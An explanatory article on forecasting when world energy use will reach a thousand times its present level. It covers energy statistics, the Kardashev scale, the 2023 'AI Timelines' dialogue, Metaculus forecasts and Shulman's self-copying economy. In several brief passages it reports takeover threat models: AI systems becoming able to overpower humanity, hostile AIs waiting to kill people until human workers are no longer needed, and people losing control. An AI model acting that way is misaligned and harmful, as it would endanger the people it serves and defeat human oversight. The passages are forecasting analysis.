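# Large multiples of present energy use as a measure of transformative change

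## Energy use today and what a tenfold or thousandfold rise means

World energy use is the energy people take each year from fuels, flowing water, wind, sunlight and uranium. It has grown about thirtyfold since 1800. Some forecasters use its further growth to measure how much technology has changed the world. They ask what year humanity, or whatever succeeds it, will use ten, a hundred or a thousand times as much energy as humanity does now. Forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) began to dispute the thousandfold version of this question in 2023. All these multiples depend on a figure for present use, which is not fully settled.

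### Energy, power and the present total

Energy is measured in joules, and power, the rate at which energy is used, is measured in watts, or joules per second. A 2,000-watt kettle running for half an hour uses one kilowatt-hour of energy. Dividing a year's energy use by the length of the year gives the average power, which is often a more convenient number. An average power of one terawatt (TW, a million million watts) over the 8,760 hours of a year amounts to 8,760 terawatt-hours (TWh) of energy.

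The Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026) puts world energy use in 2025 at 600.31 exajoules (an exajoule is 10^18 joules). At about 278 TWh per exajoule, that is roughly 167,000 TWh, or an average power of 19 TW. Divided among some 8.2 billion people, it is about 2,300 watts each, a little more than a kettle uses running day and night. Fossil fuels supplied 86% of the total.

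These figures are for primary energy, which is energy as people take it from nature, before conversion losses. A coal plant turns about a third of the energy in its coal into electricity and loses the rest as heat, and a petrol engine is even less efficient. The Energy Institute estimates that only a third of the world's supply ends up as useful energy, meaning the motion, heat and light that consumers want.

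Primary energy is hard to measure for solar panels, wind turbines and dams because they burn no fuel. Until recently the Energy Institute, and with it the statistics website Our World in Data, used the substitution method, which counts the fuel a typical power station would have burned to make the same electricity. The Institute now uses the physical energy content method, which counts solar, wind and hydroelectric power simply as the electricity they deliver. *How primary energy is measured has changed across our charts* (Ritchie and Rosado, 2026) gives the example of 100 TWh of electricity. If generated from coal, this counts as 300 TWh of primary energy under either method. The same amount of solar electricity counts as 250 TWh under the old method and 100 TWh under the new one. The figure for nuclear power rises from 250 to about 300 TWh because the new method counts the reactor's heat.

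This is why there are two figures for "today". A few years ago, forecasters used about 180,000 TWh for 2022, or about 20 TW. The Energy Institute's current figure for that year is 568.58 EJ, which converts to about 158,000 TWh, or 18 TW. The change of method accounts for roughly half of the gap. Most of the other half is traditional biomass, the firewood, dung and crop waste that poor households burn. The older series included a separate estimate for it, as the notes to Our World in Data's *Oil (TWh, substituted energy)* (2025) explain, whereas the Energy Institute counts only commercially traded fuels.

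The disagreement over the starting figure hardly affects the date of a thousandfold rise. A baseline 14% higher delays it by six or seven years if energy use grows at 2% a year, and by about ten weeks if energy use doubles every year. How future supply is counted matters much more. If a much larger civilisation gets almost all its energy from solar panels, a thousand times the 2022 total is about 18,000 TW of solar electricity under the physical content method. Under the substitution method, which multiplies solar output by 2.5, about 8,200 TW would be enough. The gap is a little more than one doubling, or forty years at 2% growth. Forecasters who name a multiple should therefore also name the method, which few of them do now.

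Two thirds of today's primary energy is wasted, and solar electricity avoids much of that waste. A thousandfold rise in primary energy, if supplied by solar electricity, could therefore mean up to a three-thousandfold rise in useful energy. The actual rise would be smaller because some energy is always lost between the panel and the user.

### Two centuries of doublings

Nobody compiled world energy statistics in 1800. Our World in Data's *Energy mix* (2026) combines historical estimates by the Canadian energy scholar Vaclav Smil for years before 1965 with Energy Institute data for 1965 onward. The older version of the series, which uses the substitution method, gives the following approximate doublings.

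| Period | World energy use at start and end (TWh a year) | Growth | Years taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1800–1890 | 5,700 to 10,700 | 1.9 times | 90 |
| 1890–1940 | 10,700 to 22,900 | 2.1 times | 50 |
| 1940–1960 | 22,900 to 41,800 | 1.8 times | 20 |
| 1960–1978 | 41,800 to 85,900 | 2.1 times | 18 |
| 1978–2018 | 85,900 to 172,500 | 2.0 times | 40 |

Growth in energy use sped up for most of two centuries and then slowed. The fastest doubling, in the 1960s and 1970s, took about 18 years, a growth rate of about 4% a year. Oil accounted for much of this growth. According to the Energy Institute, world oil consumption grew by 7.8% a year before the 1973 price shock, fast enough to double in a little over nine years, but by only 2.2% a year between then and the 1979 shock. Total energy supply grew by 1.7% in 2025 and by an average of 1.4% a year over the decade from 2015, a rate at which it doubles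 in fifty years.

The historical growth rate of energy use depends on the period chosen. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (2024), a study of how far growing energy use would heat a planet, starts from about 6,000 TWh in 1800 and takes average growth since then to be about 2% a year. Calculating from the endpoints in the table gives a rate closer to 1.6%. *2060* (2022), a paper on humanity's future energy use, measures from 1965 to 2020 and gets 2.43%. None of these figures is wrong, and 2% is a fair round number for the industrial era, though growth has been slower lately.

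The table shows that energy use doubled five times between 1800 and 2018, a period that includes steam power, the motor car and the electrification of most of the world. A thousandfold rise would take ten more doublings.

### How long a multiple takes

Ten doublings multiply a quantity by 1,024, so for practical purposes a thousandfold rise and ten doublings are the same thing. A tenfold rise takes about 3.3 doublings and a hundredfold rise about 6.6. If energy use grows by a constant fraction *g* each year, the number of years *t* that it needs to reach a multiple *M* is

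*t* = ln *M* / ln(1 + *g*)

where ln is the natural logarithm. The doubling time is the case *M* = 2. For growth of a few percent a year, dividing 70 by the percentage gives nearly the same answer: growth of 2% a year means a doubling time of 35 years.

A thousandfold rise is about ten doublings, which take about 350 years at 2% annual growth. It would take about 500 years at the 1.4% of the past decade and about 290 at the 2.43% of 1965–2020. If humanity could sustain the record pace of the 1960s and 1970s, it would take about 180 years. A thousandfold rise within a century requires growth of a little over 7% a year. Energy use would have to double every two years, growing 41% a year, to rise that much in twenty years, and double every year to do so in ten.

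Most of the growth in such a sequence comes at the end. In the ten-year case, energy use after five years is 32 times the present level. That would already be an unprecedented upheaval, but it is only about 3% of the thousandfold level. The tenth doubling adds some 500 times today's supply in a single year. A constraint such as a shortage of some material, or of places to put the equipment, may therefore go unnoticed at ten times present use and limit growth only in the last three or four doublings. The formula also assumes a constant growth rate, which the historical table gives little reason to expect.

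### The Kardashev scale

Astronomers compared civilisations by energy use long before AI forecasters did. In 1964 the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev wanted to know how much power an extraterrestrial civilisation could put into a radio transmitter, because that determines how far away its signal could be detected from Earth. He sorted civilisations into three types, of which Type II uses the whole output of its star, about 4 × 10^26 watts, and Type III the output of its galaxy, about 4 × 10^37 watts.

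In 1964 Kardashev defined a Type I civilisation as one at a technological level "close to the level presently attained on the earth", consuming about 4 × 10^19 ergs per second (quoted in Centauri Dreams' *What Kardashev Really Said*, 2014). That is 4 TW, roughly what the world used at the time. By this definition humanity was already a Type I civilisation when he wrote, and it now uses nearly five times that power. Popular accounts usually define Type I differently, as a civilisation that has mastered the energy of its planet, and place humanity some way short of it.

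The higher threshold comes from the American astronomer Carl Sagan. The gaps between Kardashev's types are enormous, and in 1973 Sagan proposed filling them with decimal steps. *A technological capability scale for civilizations from the Kardashev and Barrow scales* (2026) quotes his wording: Type 1.0 uses 10^16 watts "for interstellar communication", Type 1.1 uses 10^17 watts, and so on, with each whole type ten thousand million times as powerful as the one below. Strictly read, Sagan was grading the power that a civilisation could devote to sending signals, but later writers have applied his steps to its total power. They have also condensed them into an equation that usually carries his name, although he seems never to have published it himself:

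K = (log₁₀ P − 6) / 10

Here P is power in watts, and K is the position on the scale. For today's 19 TW, or 1.9 × 10^13 watts, the logarithm is 13.28; subtracting 6 and dividing by 10 gives K = 0.73. Each tenfold rise in power adds 0.1 to K, and each doubling adds about 0.03. Humanity would reach Sagan's Type I (K = 1) at about 525 times present use. A thousandfold rise would add 0.3 and bring it just past that point, to K = 1.03.

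Because the scale is logarithmic, K barely changes over a human lifetime. Sagan put the civilisation of his day at "something like Type 0.7", and *Kardashev's Classification at 50+* (2016), by the Serbian astronomer Milan Ćirković, calculates 0.72 for 2012. Ćirković also cautions against taking the scale's energy values literally, and his advice applies well to the threshold at 1.0. Sagan gave no physical reason for choosing 10^16 watts, and nothing in particular happens to a civilisation that crosses it. Some later authors instead equate Type I with all the sunlight that reaches the Earth, about 17 times as much power. The match between "a thousand times today" and "Type I" is a coincidence of round numbers, useful mainly for a rough sense of scale.

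Dates for reaching Type I depend almost entirely on the assumed growth rate. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), a review of how astronomers might detect alien technology, extrapolates growth since 1975 to reach a date of around 2500. If Type I means 10^16 watts, that implies growth of about 1.3% a year; at 2%, the date would be around 2340 (own calculation).

Metaculus' *When will humanity use more than one millionth of the sun's energy* (2020) is a question on a forecasting site about a level some 20 million times present use (19 million times, on the older total of 20 TW). By February 2025 it had drawn 63 forecasters. Their combined forecast had a median of 2314, with the middle half running from 2103 to 4319 and 18% of the probability beyond the year 10,000. The median deserves little weight as a prediction, because the forecasters were few and none of them can expect to see a forecast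 for 2314 tested. The growth it implies is more instructive. Reaching that level by 2314 means doubling energy use every twelve years for almost three centuries, faster than in any period since 1800. The 2103 date means doubling about every three years, and the 4319 date about every 95 years, which is close to the pace of 1800–1890, the slowest period in the historical table.

The table below starts from the 2025 total of 19 TW and applies steady growth of 2% a year; all its entries are arithmetic.

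| Level of energy use | Average power (watts) | K | Doublings from today | Years at 2% growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 1.9 × 10^13 | 0.73 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 times today | 1.9 × 10^14 | 0.83 | 3.3 | about 120 |
| 100 times today | 1.9 × 10^15 | 0.93 | 6.6 | about 230 |
| 1,000 times today | 1.9 × 10^16 | 1.03 | 10 | about 350 |
| One millionth of the Sun's output (about 20 million times today) | 3.8 × 10^20 | 1.46 | 24 | about 850 |

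## Why forecasters ask when energy use will be a thousand times greater

The question of when energy use will be a thousand times greater entered the debate about AI through *AI Timelines*, a written dialogue that Oliver Habryka hosted in November 2023 on LessWrong, an online forum he helps to run. His three guests were Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation; Daniel Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI; and Ege Erdil of Epoch, an institute that studies trends in AI. Each had spent hundreds of hours trying to forecast AI, and their forecasts still differed by decades.

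Habryka asked them in what year AI systems would be able to replace 99% of the jobs that people now do entirely remotely, and in what year "the energy consumption of humanity or its descendants" would be a thousand times greater than it was then. He called both questions "very far from a perfect operationalization of AI risk", meaning that both leave out much of the worry about AI in making it measurable. He thought most people would expect both events to come later than whatever they mean by their AI "timelines", but he expected the answers to reveal most of the disagreement.

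### How far apart the answers were

The table gives each forecaster's median date, which the forecaster thought was equally likely to be too early or too late. The last row is calculated rather than forecast.

| | Kokotajlo | Cotra | Erdil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years until AI could replace 99% of remote jobs | 4 | 13 | 40 |
| Year when energy use is 1,000 times greater | 2031 | on a graph only | 2177 |
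| Years from 2023 to that date | 8 | – | 154 |

Kokotajlo's and Erdil's forecasts differed by a factor of ten on jobs, a gap of 36 years, and by a factor of nineteen on energy, a gap of 146 years. Habryka showed Cotra's energy forecast as a curve with a dotted line at the median but no number beside it. Erdil's median was beyond the right edge of the same graph, so *AI Timelines* gives the year in a caption.

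Kokotajlo and Erdil differ more on the energy question because they disagreed both about when AI will be able to do most work and about how quickly industry would grow once it could. Kokotajlo expected the thousandfold rise about four years after the jobs milestone, since he thinks superintelligent AI would soon be running a robot economy that builds more of itself. Erdil's two medians are more than a century apart, but the gap is not his estimate of how long the growth would take. He gave a one-in-three chance that AI able to replace people would take more than 75 years to arrive, and a one-in-five chance that it would take more than 175. Those slow cases make his energy median later, however fast growth might be afterwards.

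Erdil's date also implies faster sustained growth in energy use than any in the historical record, even though Erdil was the sceptic in the dialogue. A thousandfold rise between 2023 and 2177 means growth of about 4.6% a year, with energy use doubling every 15 years. The fastest doubling on record, in the 1960s and 1970s, took 18 years.

However, the dialogue contains almost no argument about energy. Erdil said in his opening statement that he distrusts arguments with wild conclusions, and gave a thousandfold rise in energy use within ten or twenty years as the case where this matters most. Another participant replied that models and debate are better guides to truth than how wild a conclusion seems, then suggested discussing the jobs question instead. Erdil agreed, and the participants spent the rest of the three hours on AI. The energy medians therefore received less scrutiny than the other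 set of numbers and deserve less confidence.

Erdil and Cotra have since shortened their AI timelines, but neither gave a new date for the thousandfold increase in energy use. In a later comment on *AI Timelines*, Erdil cut his median for remote jobs from 40 years to 30, largely because AI companies' revenue had grown faster than he expected. Cotra wrote that her timelines had become substantially shorter, mainly because AI agents had improved at tasks lasting a few hours almost twice as fast as she had expected.

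Forecasters on Metaculus have answered a related question, and their estimates are much closer to present energy use than Kokotajlo's. By November 2025, 28 forecasters had answered *Five years after AGI, what will be humanity's energy consumption?* (Metaculus, 2024), and their combined estimate was 422,000 TWh, about two and a half times the present total. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI able to do nearly all the intellectual work people do, though definitions vary.) In February 2025, when the question had 19 forecasters, they put the chance of more than 100 million TWh at 0.4%, and even that threshold is only about 600 times present use. A companion question, *Five years after AGI, will a Dyson swarm be under construction?* (will_aldred, 2024), asks about a vast array of solar collectors orbiting the Sun, and 46 forecasters put the chance at 0.3%.

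These forecasters gave less than one chance in 250 to the outcome Kokotajlo treated as likely. There were few of them, and they may have disagreed with him partly because of what they took AGI to be. Someone who expects the first AGI to be expensive and unreliable can expect little from its first five years without disputing what a later system might do.

### What the wording covers

Habryka did not explain the phrase "humanity or its descendants", but its purpose is fairly clear. If AI systems replaced people, humanity's own energy use would fall to nothing while the machines' use might soar. A measure of humanity's use alone would show this transformation as a decline. "Descendants" can include AI systems, people living off the Earth, and digital copies of human minds, a possibility the participants discussed briefly. On this reading, it must also include an AI that had killed its makers,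 so a thousandfold increase in energy use would not necessarily be a good outcome.

The word "human" in "human energy use" makes no difference today. A data centre's electricity already counts because people own the data centre and pay the bill. The word would matter only if machines came to own themselves, or if ownership stopped meaning much.

One commenter on the dialogue understood that Habryka had chosen a thousand to match the order of magnitude of the sunlight reaching the Earth. The match is loose, since that sunlight is closer to nine thousand times present energy use. A round number of about this size is also useful because ordinary growth would take centuries to reach it. Do the Math's *Galactic-Scale Energy* (2011) finds that energy use in the United States grew by a steady 2.9% a year from 1650 onward. Even at that rate, which reflects the settlement of a continent as well as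 industrialisation, a thousandfold rise would take about 240 years. Anyone who forecasts a thousandfold rise this century must therefore expect a new cause of growth. A tenfold rise would be a weaker sign of transformative change, because a century of growth at 2.3% a year would produce it without any new cause.

"Energy consumption" is the least precise term in the question, because Habryka did not specify how to count solar power. The choice of method changes the total by a little more than one doubling. That difference amounts to months in Kokotajlo's forecast and fifteen to twenty years at the pace Erdil's median implies, which is still small compared with Erdil's uncertainty about everything else.

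### Joules instead of prices and job titles

The case for an energy threshold is largely that the alternatives have problems. Forecasters most often ask when AGI will arrive, but Erdil predicted in the dialogue that the term would become less and less meaningful as systems met some definitions of it and not others. He said a system might pass for human in casual conversation and still be unable to hold an ordinary job.

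In one example from the dialogue, the three specialists did not agree on what a scenario described. Kokotajlo sketched it in six stages and asked the others how each stage would change their probability of AGI by 2027. At the fifth stage, an AI is "basically doing all the work" of machine-learning research at the company that built it, while people watch and make suggestions. Erdil's probability rose from 30% to 95% at that stage, which surprised Cotra because Erdil's timelines were the longest of the three. Erdil had pictured an AI running the whole laboratory. If it did only the research, he said, he might raise his estimate slightly or not at all.

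The question about remote jobs is more concrete, but employment statistics can't settle it because it concerns what AI would be able to do, not what employers do with it. Erdil thought that even perfect digital copies of productive workers would take several years, perhaps a decade, to change the economy, because people would be slow to use them. A forecaster could therefore be right about AI's ability without any effect appearing in the statistics. It is also hard to decide what belongs in the 99%, because the mix of remote jobs will change as AI improves.

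Governments publish official statistics on gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything an economy produces. But economists must use prices to add up different goods, such as loaves and computers, and prices shift as technology advances. Suppose an economy makes 100 loaves at $1 each and one computer at $100. Some years later it makes 100 loaves, still at $1, and 1,000 computers at 10 cents each. At the old prices, output has grown about 500-fold, from $200 to $100,100. At the new prices, it has doubled, from $100.10 to $200. Both calculations are valid. Statistical agencies reduce the problem by updating the prices every year and linking the results, though the total then depends on the path prices took.

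AI could cause such a collapse in the price of anything that takes mostly thought to produce. An economy run by machines might also supply many of its needs without buying or selling, so statisticians would have no prices to use.

Energy use can be measured without prices, because a joule in 1800 is the same as a joule in 2177, whoever uses it. Different ways of counting solar power change the total by a factor of about two, while the two GDP answers in the example differ by a factor of 250. The example is deliberately extreme, but it shows the kind of error that a physical measure avoids.

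### The argument against GDP, applied to energy

Three years before the dialogue, Kokotajlo (2020) had raised a different objection to GDP in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*. AI forecasters then commonly used GDP to define the milestones they were predicting. Cotra had described transformative AI as software that makes the world economy grow ten times faster. Paul Christiano, another AI researcher, had defined a slow "takeoff" as one in which world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year. Kokotajlo argued that these definitions measured the wrong event, because what matters to someone trying to reduce the risk is the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to influence how things turn out.

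Kokotajlo argued that advances in AI would cause both faster economic growth and the point of no return, when human control ends. But each might result from different advances, after a different delay. If so, the two dates have no particular reason to coincide, and he put the burden of proof on anyone who claims that they do. He compared using GDP trends to predict AI to using temperature trends to predict how much fossil fuel people will burn.

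He offered several ways in which people could lose control before economic growth accelerated. An AI that costs a million dollars a day to run is far too expensive to replace ordinary workers, but it might be worth the price to a political faction that wants a brilliant strategist. Speeding up the world economy means designing products, building factories and displacing established firms. Politics or war can move faster than that, as when Cortés conquered Mexico in two years. Rival governments might also keep their best systems off the market, so the economy might not grow rapidly even though the technology for it existed.

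Kokotajlo found a precedent in European expansion. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies and dominated the oceans, yet world output was still on roughly the path it had followed since antiquity. Growth picked up strongly only around 1850. Someone watching for an economic acceleration would have noticed the change in the world's balance of power about 150 years late. He warned against leaning heavily on the analogy, and claimed only that the point of no return might come before the growth, not that it must. In the discussion beneath *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, he also accepted that the GDP of the most advanced countries would be a better indicator than world GDP, because growth would presumably accelerate there first.

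Nearly all of this counts against energy use as a measure too, and the delays are probably longer. A company can raise GDP by selling AI services from existing data centres, but multiplying the world's energy supply requires building the equipment that captures the energy. By early 2025 Kokotajlo expected AGI around 2027, superintelligence within a year after that, and a self-copying robot economy within about three more years, with a thousandfold rise in energy use at that point or shortly after. If energy use rose a thousandfold over those last three years at an even pace, it would double about every three and a half months. The Energy Institute publishes each year's total the following year, so energy use might have doubled several more times before the first startling figure appeared. On Kokotajlo's account, superintelligence would have been at work throughout this growth.

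The energy threshold is therefore of little use as an alarm. It is more useful for making forecasters commit to claims about the physical world, which was closer to Habryka's purpose. Anyone who predicts a thousandfold rise in energy use by 2031 must also expect an enormous amount of construction, whereas someone who says AI will "change everything" may only mean that every office will have chatbots.

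Kokotajlo anticipated the defence that GDP is at least concrete and easy to measure. He answered that he preferred a vague definition of the right thing to a precise definition of the wrong thing, and he thought the market value of leading AI projects was a better proxy than world output. That preference is reasonable for someone deciding what to do next year, but it is less helpful for comparing two people's forecasts, because they can disagree without noticing if the definition is vague.

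### Energy as a measure of societies

Anthropologists and historians measured societies by their energy use long before anyone used it to date the effects of AI. The British geographer James Fairgrieve wrote in 1915 that history, on its material side, is the story of people's growing control over energy. He thought every advance let people either harness more energy or waste less. The archaeologists V. Gordon Childe and Graham Clark developed similar ideas in the 1930s and 1940s, but *Culture and Energy Usage* credits the American anthropologist Leslie White with the first full theory.

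White proposed in 1943 that, other things being equal, culture develops as people harness more energy per head each year, or as their tools put that energy to work more efficiently. He wrote this as a product:

C = E × T

Here E is energy per person per year, T is the efficiency of the technology that uses it, and C is the degree of cultural development. White divided history into stages by the source of energy: human muscle, then domesticated animals, cultivated plants, fossil fuels and finally nuclear energy. In his 1959 book *The Evolution of Culture*, he set out the theory at length and applied it to the period from early humans to the fall of Rome.

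Habryka's question measures energy use (E) but not the efficiency with which technology uses it (T). If a society used the same energy as today but got ten times as much out of each joule, it would have advanced tenfold by White's formula but not at all by Habryka's measure. The question also uses total energy, whereas White used energy per person. World energy use has grown about thirtyfold since 1800, but the population has grown roughly eightfold, so each person uses only about four times as much. Total energy is probably the better measure for a future that might include AI systems, because nobody knows how to count individuals among programs that can copy themselves.

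White's theory also raises the causal question, central to *Culture and Energy Usage*, of whether a society can decide how much energy it uses and what would follow if it did. If more energy makes a society more capable, building power stations is a way to bring about transformation. Greater energy use could instead be a symptom of transformation, because capable societies find uses for more energy. Forecasters do not have to settle this, since energy use can date a transformation even if it is only a symptom. But they need the connection between energy and capability to hold far outside the conditions in which anyone has observed it.

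The historian Ian Morris made the most systematic attempt to quantify the idea. *Social Development* (Morris 2010) compared East and West from 14,000 BCE to 2000 CE. Morris defined social development as a group's ability to master its physical and intellectual surroundings and get things done. To score it, he looked for traits that were relevant, independent of culture, independent of one another, adequately documented, free of serious dispute among experts, and convenient to use.

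Energy does well on most of these. It has the same meaning in every culture, the records are good for recent decades, and experts' totals for the present differ by a modest percentage. Its relevance is harder to establish. Morris did not think energy was enough by itself, even for the past. *The Measure of Civilization* describes his index, which combines energy capture per head with three other traits: organisation, information technology and the capacity to make war. He wanted as few traits as would cover his definition, so he included these three because he thought energy would leave something out. Leaving out information technology is a problem in a forecast about AI.

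### What the threshold can miss

Morris insisted that his scores measure neither moral worth nor happiness. He wrote that although modern Japan has far more mastery over its surroundings than medieval Japan, it does not follow that its people are better, luckier or happier. The same caution applies even more to a thousandfold rise in energy use, which might accompany general abundance, a permanent war economy, or machines pursuing their own goals on a planet without people. The Metaculus series on life after AGI therefore has separate questions on energy use, life satisfaction (will_aldred, 2024), the extent of democracy, and extinction.

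Energy is also an input. It limits what a civilisation can do, but two civilisations with the same supply might use it very differently. AI could cure most diseases, settle long-standing problems in mathematics or take over the work of government with close to the present energy supply. That would be a transformation by the job-automation measure or in any ordinary sense of the word, yet energy use might not reach a thousand times its present level for centuries. The thousandfold measure is therefore more likely to miss a transformation than to indicate one falsely, since energy use could hardly rise that much within a few decades without radical change.

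A civilisation might choose not to grow. Governments could agree to limit self-copying industry because they feared losing control of it or wanted to keep the landscape as it is. A superintelligent AI that governed on people's behalf might do the same. One of the commenters who thought vast growth plausible within five years of AGI added that this assumed policy or coordination did not restrict it. A forecaster who expects such restraint will give a late date for energy, or no date, even while agreeing with Kokotajlo about what AI will be able to do. The median alone does not show which of these views a person holds.

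Human extinction could either raise energy use or end it. On Metaculus, 142 forecasters gave a 2% chance to *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?* (will_aldred, 2024). If people died and machines went on building, energy use would rise and the thousandfold question would resolve in the ordinary way. If nothing survived that used energy on purpose, energy use would fall to zero. Some forecasters seem to allow for a collapse in their answers to Metaculus' *What will be global direct primary energy consumption (in terawatt-hours) in 2100?* The median of the 15 forecasts was 1.19 million TWh, about seven times the present total. But the forecasters also put 13.3% of their probability below 10,000 TWh, less than the world used in 1890, and it is hard to see how energy use could fall so far without a catastrophe. A forecaster who gives collapse a chance of that size will have a later median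 date for the thousandfold rise, for reasons unrelated to how fast industry can grow.

### The bet that Kokotajlo declined

Around the start of 2025, a reader of the dialogue offered Kokotajlo a bet on his energy forecast, with each side staking €10,000. Kokotajlo would win if energy use in 2027, according to Our World in Data, was more than 31.6 times that of 2023. The reader chose this threshold because, at constant growth, a thousandfold rise from 2023 to 2031 implies a rise of 1000^(4/8), or 31.6 times, by 2027.

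Kokotajlo replied that he expected almost all of the increase to come after superintelligence, in the last few years before the threshold, rather than at a constant rate. His median for energy use in 2027 was the same as the reader's, though their forecasts for 2031 differed by a very large factor. The 1.7% growth in world energy supply in 2025 is therefore not evidence for or against his view, because both expected ordinary growth that early. He added that if energy use did soar by 2027, AI would have moved much faster than he expected, and probably neither of them would be around to settle up.

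The reader then proposed a bet on whether superintelligence, as Metaculus defines it, would arrive by the end of 2028. Kokotajlo thought money would be worth much less to him after AGI than before it. If he won, he would be paid when he had little use for the money, and if he lost, he would have to pay when he still needed it. Even odds would therefore be a bad deal for him, although he thought the event more likely than not.

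The usual remedy is for the sceptic to pay first. The reader would hand over €10,000 at once, and Kokotajlo would return €20,000, adjusted for inflation, if superintelligence had not appeared by an agreed date. But that is a loan with an unusual repayment clause, and Kokotajlo pointed out that he could borrow from a bank at a lower rate. The reader worked out how long he himself could afford to wait. If he had a 90% chance of winning, he could expect €18,000 back, and €10,000 invested at 5% a year grows to that sum in

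ln(1.8) / ln(1.05) ≈ 12 years.

A date more than twelve years away would leave him worse off than investing the money. He meant to give his winnings to charity, and the limit fell to six years once he allowed for his donations doing less good the longer he waited. He also expected the stock market to do better than it had in the past, which brought the limit down to about 2028. He conceded that with so short a term, Kokotajlo would do better with an ordinary loan.

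Kokotajlo also rejected a final version, which fixed the stakes in January 2025 dollars. He said the reader was asking him to accept an expected loss to prove he was sincere. He had already made several small bets of this kind, worth about $1,000 in total and due in 2027 and 2030, and he did not think they had been rational. He had also left his family's student loans unpaid and bought a car on the longest credit he could get, because he did not expect to have to pay the money back.

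## The view that it will happen within years of human-level AI

Kokotajlo's forecast depends on AGI, superintelligence (AI far better than the best people at nearly all intellectual work) and a self-copying robot economy following one another within about four years, starting around 2027. It does not extrapolate energy statistics. The exact date of the thousandfold rise would depend on how fast the robot economy doubled.

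People who hold this view do not claim that present-day industry could grow so fast. One critic of the 2023 dialogue put the chance of a thousandfold rise in energy use within 10 to 20 years below 0.1%, partly because people need five to ten years to build a sizeable power plant. A defender of the fast forecast agreed that nothing resembling human industrial society would grow that fast, but he worried that a million superintelligent AIs commanding an obedient country might design an economy that grows much faster.

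### Why four years separate the two medians

One reader of the dialogue asked why Kokotajlo left four years between AI that could do 99% of remote jobs and the thousandfold rise. The reader had assumed that superintelligence would follow almost at once and that energy use would soar soon after. Kokotajlo answered by distinguishing four events, which he expected in this order:

1. AI becomes able to do 99% of the tasks that people did remotely in 2023.
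2. AI systems become able to overpower humanity.
3. AI becomes able to do 99% of all the tasks of 2023, including physical ones.
4. AI actually does 99% of those tasks.

He guessed that the first three would happen within a single year, possibly a month. Overpowering people would require an AI agent capable of difficult original research, but probably not the sophisticated robots needed for physical work. Actual automation comes last because somebody has to build the machines, which takes most of the four years. He added that hostile AIs might plausibly wait until this last stage to kill anyone, since they would need human workers until then.

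### Why energy statistics would show little until late

Kokotajlo rejected the proposed bet's assumption of constant growth because he expects nearly all the increase to come from a robot economy that does not yet exist.

A worked example shows how late the change would appear. Suppose a robot economy begins by using 0.1% of the world's present energy, about 19 gigawatts, and reaches a thousand times the present total three years later. Its energy use must grow a millionfold, which takes twenty doublings, one about every 55 days. The table assumes that the rest of the world's energy use stays constant, and all its entries are calculated from these assumptions.

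| Months after the start | Robot economy's energy use, relative to today's world total | World total, relative to today |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 1.001 |
| 6 | 1% | 1.01 |
| 12 | 10% | 1.1 |
| 18 | 100% | 2 |
| 24 | 10 times | 11 |
| 30 | 100 times | 101 |
| 36 | 1,000 times | 1,001 |

In this example, the robot economy has added only 1% to world energy use after six months, less than the world's ordinary growth in a year. Halfway through, world energy use has only doubled. The forecast is also demanding, because a robot economy that starts small needs about twice as many doublings as there are in a thousandfold increase.

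### Shulman's account of an economy that copies itself

The fullest explanation of how an economy might double so quickly comes from Carl Shulman, an independent researcher, in a 2024 podcast interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice non-profit (*Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*). He begins by noting that a human brain runs on 20 watts, which costs a fraction of a cent an hour in electricity. An AI with equally efficient hardware, he argues, could therefore do the work of a $100-an-hour professional for almost nothing.

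Today's chips are less efficient than that, but Shulman thinks they are already cheap compared with the labour they might replace. He estimates that an H100, an AI chip that cost about $30,000, performs about as many calculations per second as a brain, though it has less memory. If software could enable it to do work worth $100 an hour, the chip would pay for itself in 300 hours, or twelve and a half days. Running continuously for a year, it would produce $876,000 worth of work, about 29 times its price.

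Chips would cost more if manufacturers tried to expand that fast. TSMC, the largest maker of advanced chips, had revenue of about $70 billion in 2022 and owned plant and equipment worth about $100 billion, which it normally pays off over many years. Recovering that cost in one year would require much higher prices, but a 29-fold margin could absorb them. Shulman expects the price of intellectual work to collapse as AI multiplies it, so the margin would not last, and the twelve-day payback describes only the start of a boom.

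The next step is to apply inexpensive AI labor to physical work. AI managers would make human workers and existing machines more productive, and AI would also supply the skilled control that robots now lack. Shulman notes that an industrial robot costs $50,000 to $100,000 and, with a good enough controller, could replace several factory workers. He expects improvements from mass production and better software, and thinks a robot could then pay for itself in well under a year.

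Robots are central to this argument because the supply of workers now limits growth. A country can build factories faster than its population grows, but each new factory is worth less if there are fewer people to run it, and world population grows by only about 1% a year. Once machines can do all the work, industry can manufacture every input it needs, including the robots that replace human workers. If it reinvests its output, the whole system can double in the time it takes to build a copy of itself.

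For power supply, Shulman starts from energy payback time, the time a power source takes to deliver the energy spent on making it. The best solar cells repay theirs in less than a year, and some studies find that thin-film cells in equatorial deserts take about eight months. Fast expansion lengthens these times because building a solar factory also takes energy, which the usual estimates spread over all the panels the factory will ever make. Shulman expects better technology to outweigh this. Solar panels cost about $1,800 per watt of capacity in the 1950s and about $1 in 2024, and he thinks a further improvement of about tenfold is physically possible. He concludes that energy supply could reach a doubling time of about one month, which would multiply it about a thousandfold in ten months.

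This step is weak because the $1,800 and $1 figures are prices, and the price of a panel can fall much further than the energy needed to make it. An eight-month payback also gives a doubling time of about eight months only if the solar industry uses nearly all its output to make more panels, leaving little for the robots and chips.

### Duckweed, chickens and factories

Shulman cites biology as evidence that fast copying is physically possible. Cyanobacteria, which live on sunlight, can double in 12 hours, and duckweed in a couple of days. Fruit flies can multiply a hundredfold in weeks, and each fly has a moving body and a small nervous system to control it.

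Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Shulman for 80,000 Hours, objected that larger and more complicated organisms reproduce more slowly. He thought mice might take a couple of months to double and that human populations grow by about 4% a year at most. He argued that the computer chip industry is more complicated than a mouse, so it might take years to double. Shulman accepted the pattern but thought it had causes that need not apply to machines. Wild animals spend much of their energy finding food, whereas farmed chickens with unlimited feed grow much larger than wild adults within six weeks. People also need years to learn adult skills, while a trained AI can be copied to every new computer.

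The point about learning is strong. The chicken is a poorer comparison, because it is the last stage of a chain that includes grain fields, mills and hatcheries. The relevant rate for a robot economy is how fast the whole chain could copy itself, not how fast a chicken grows.

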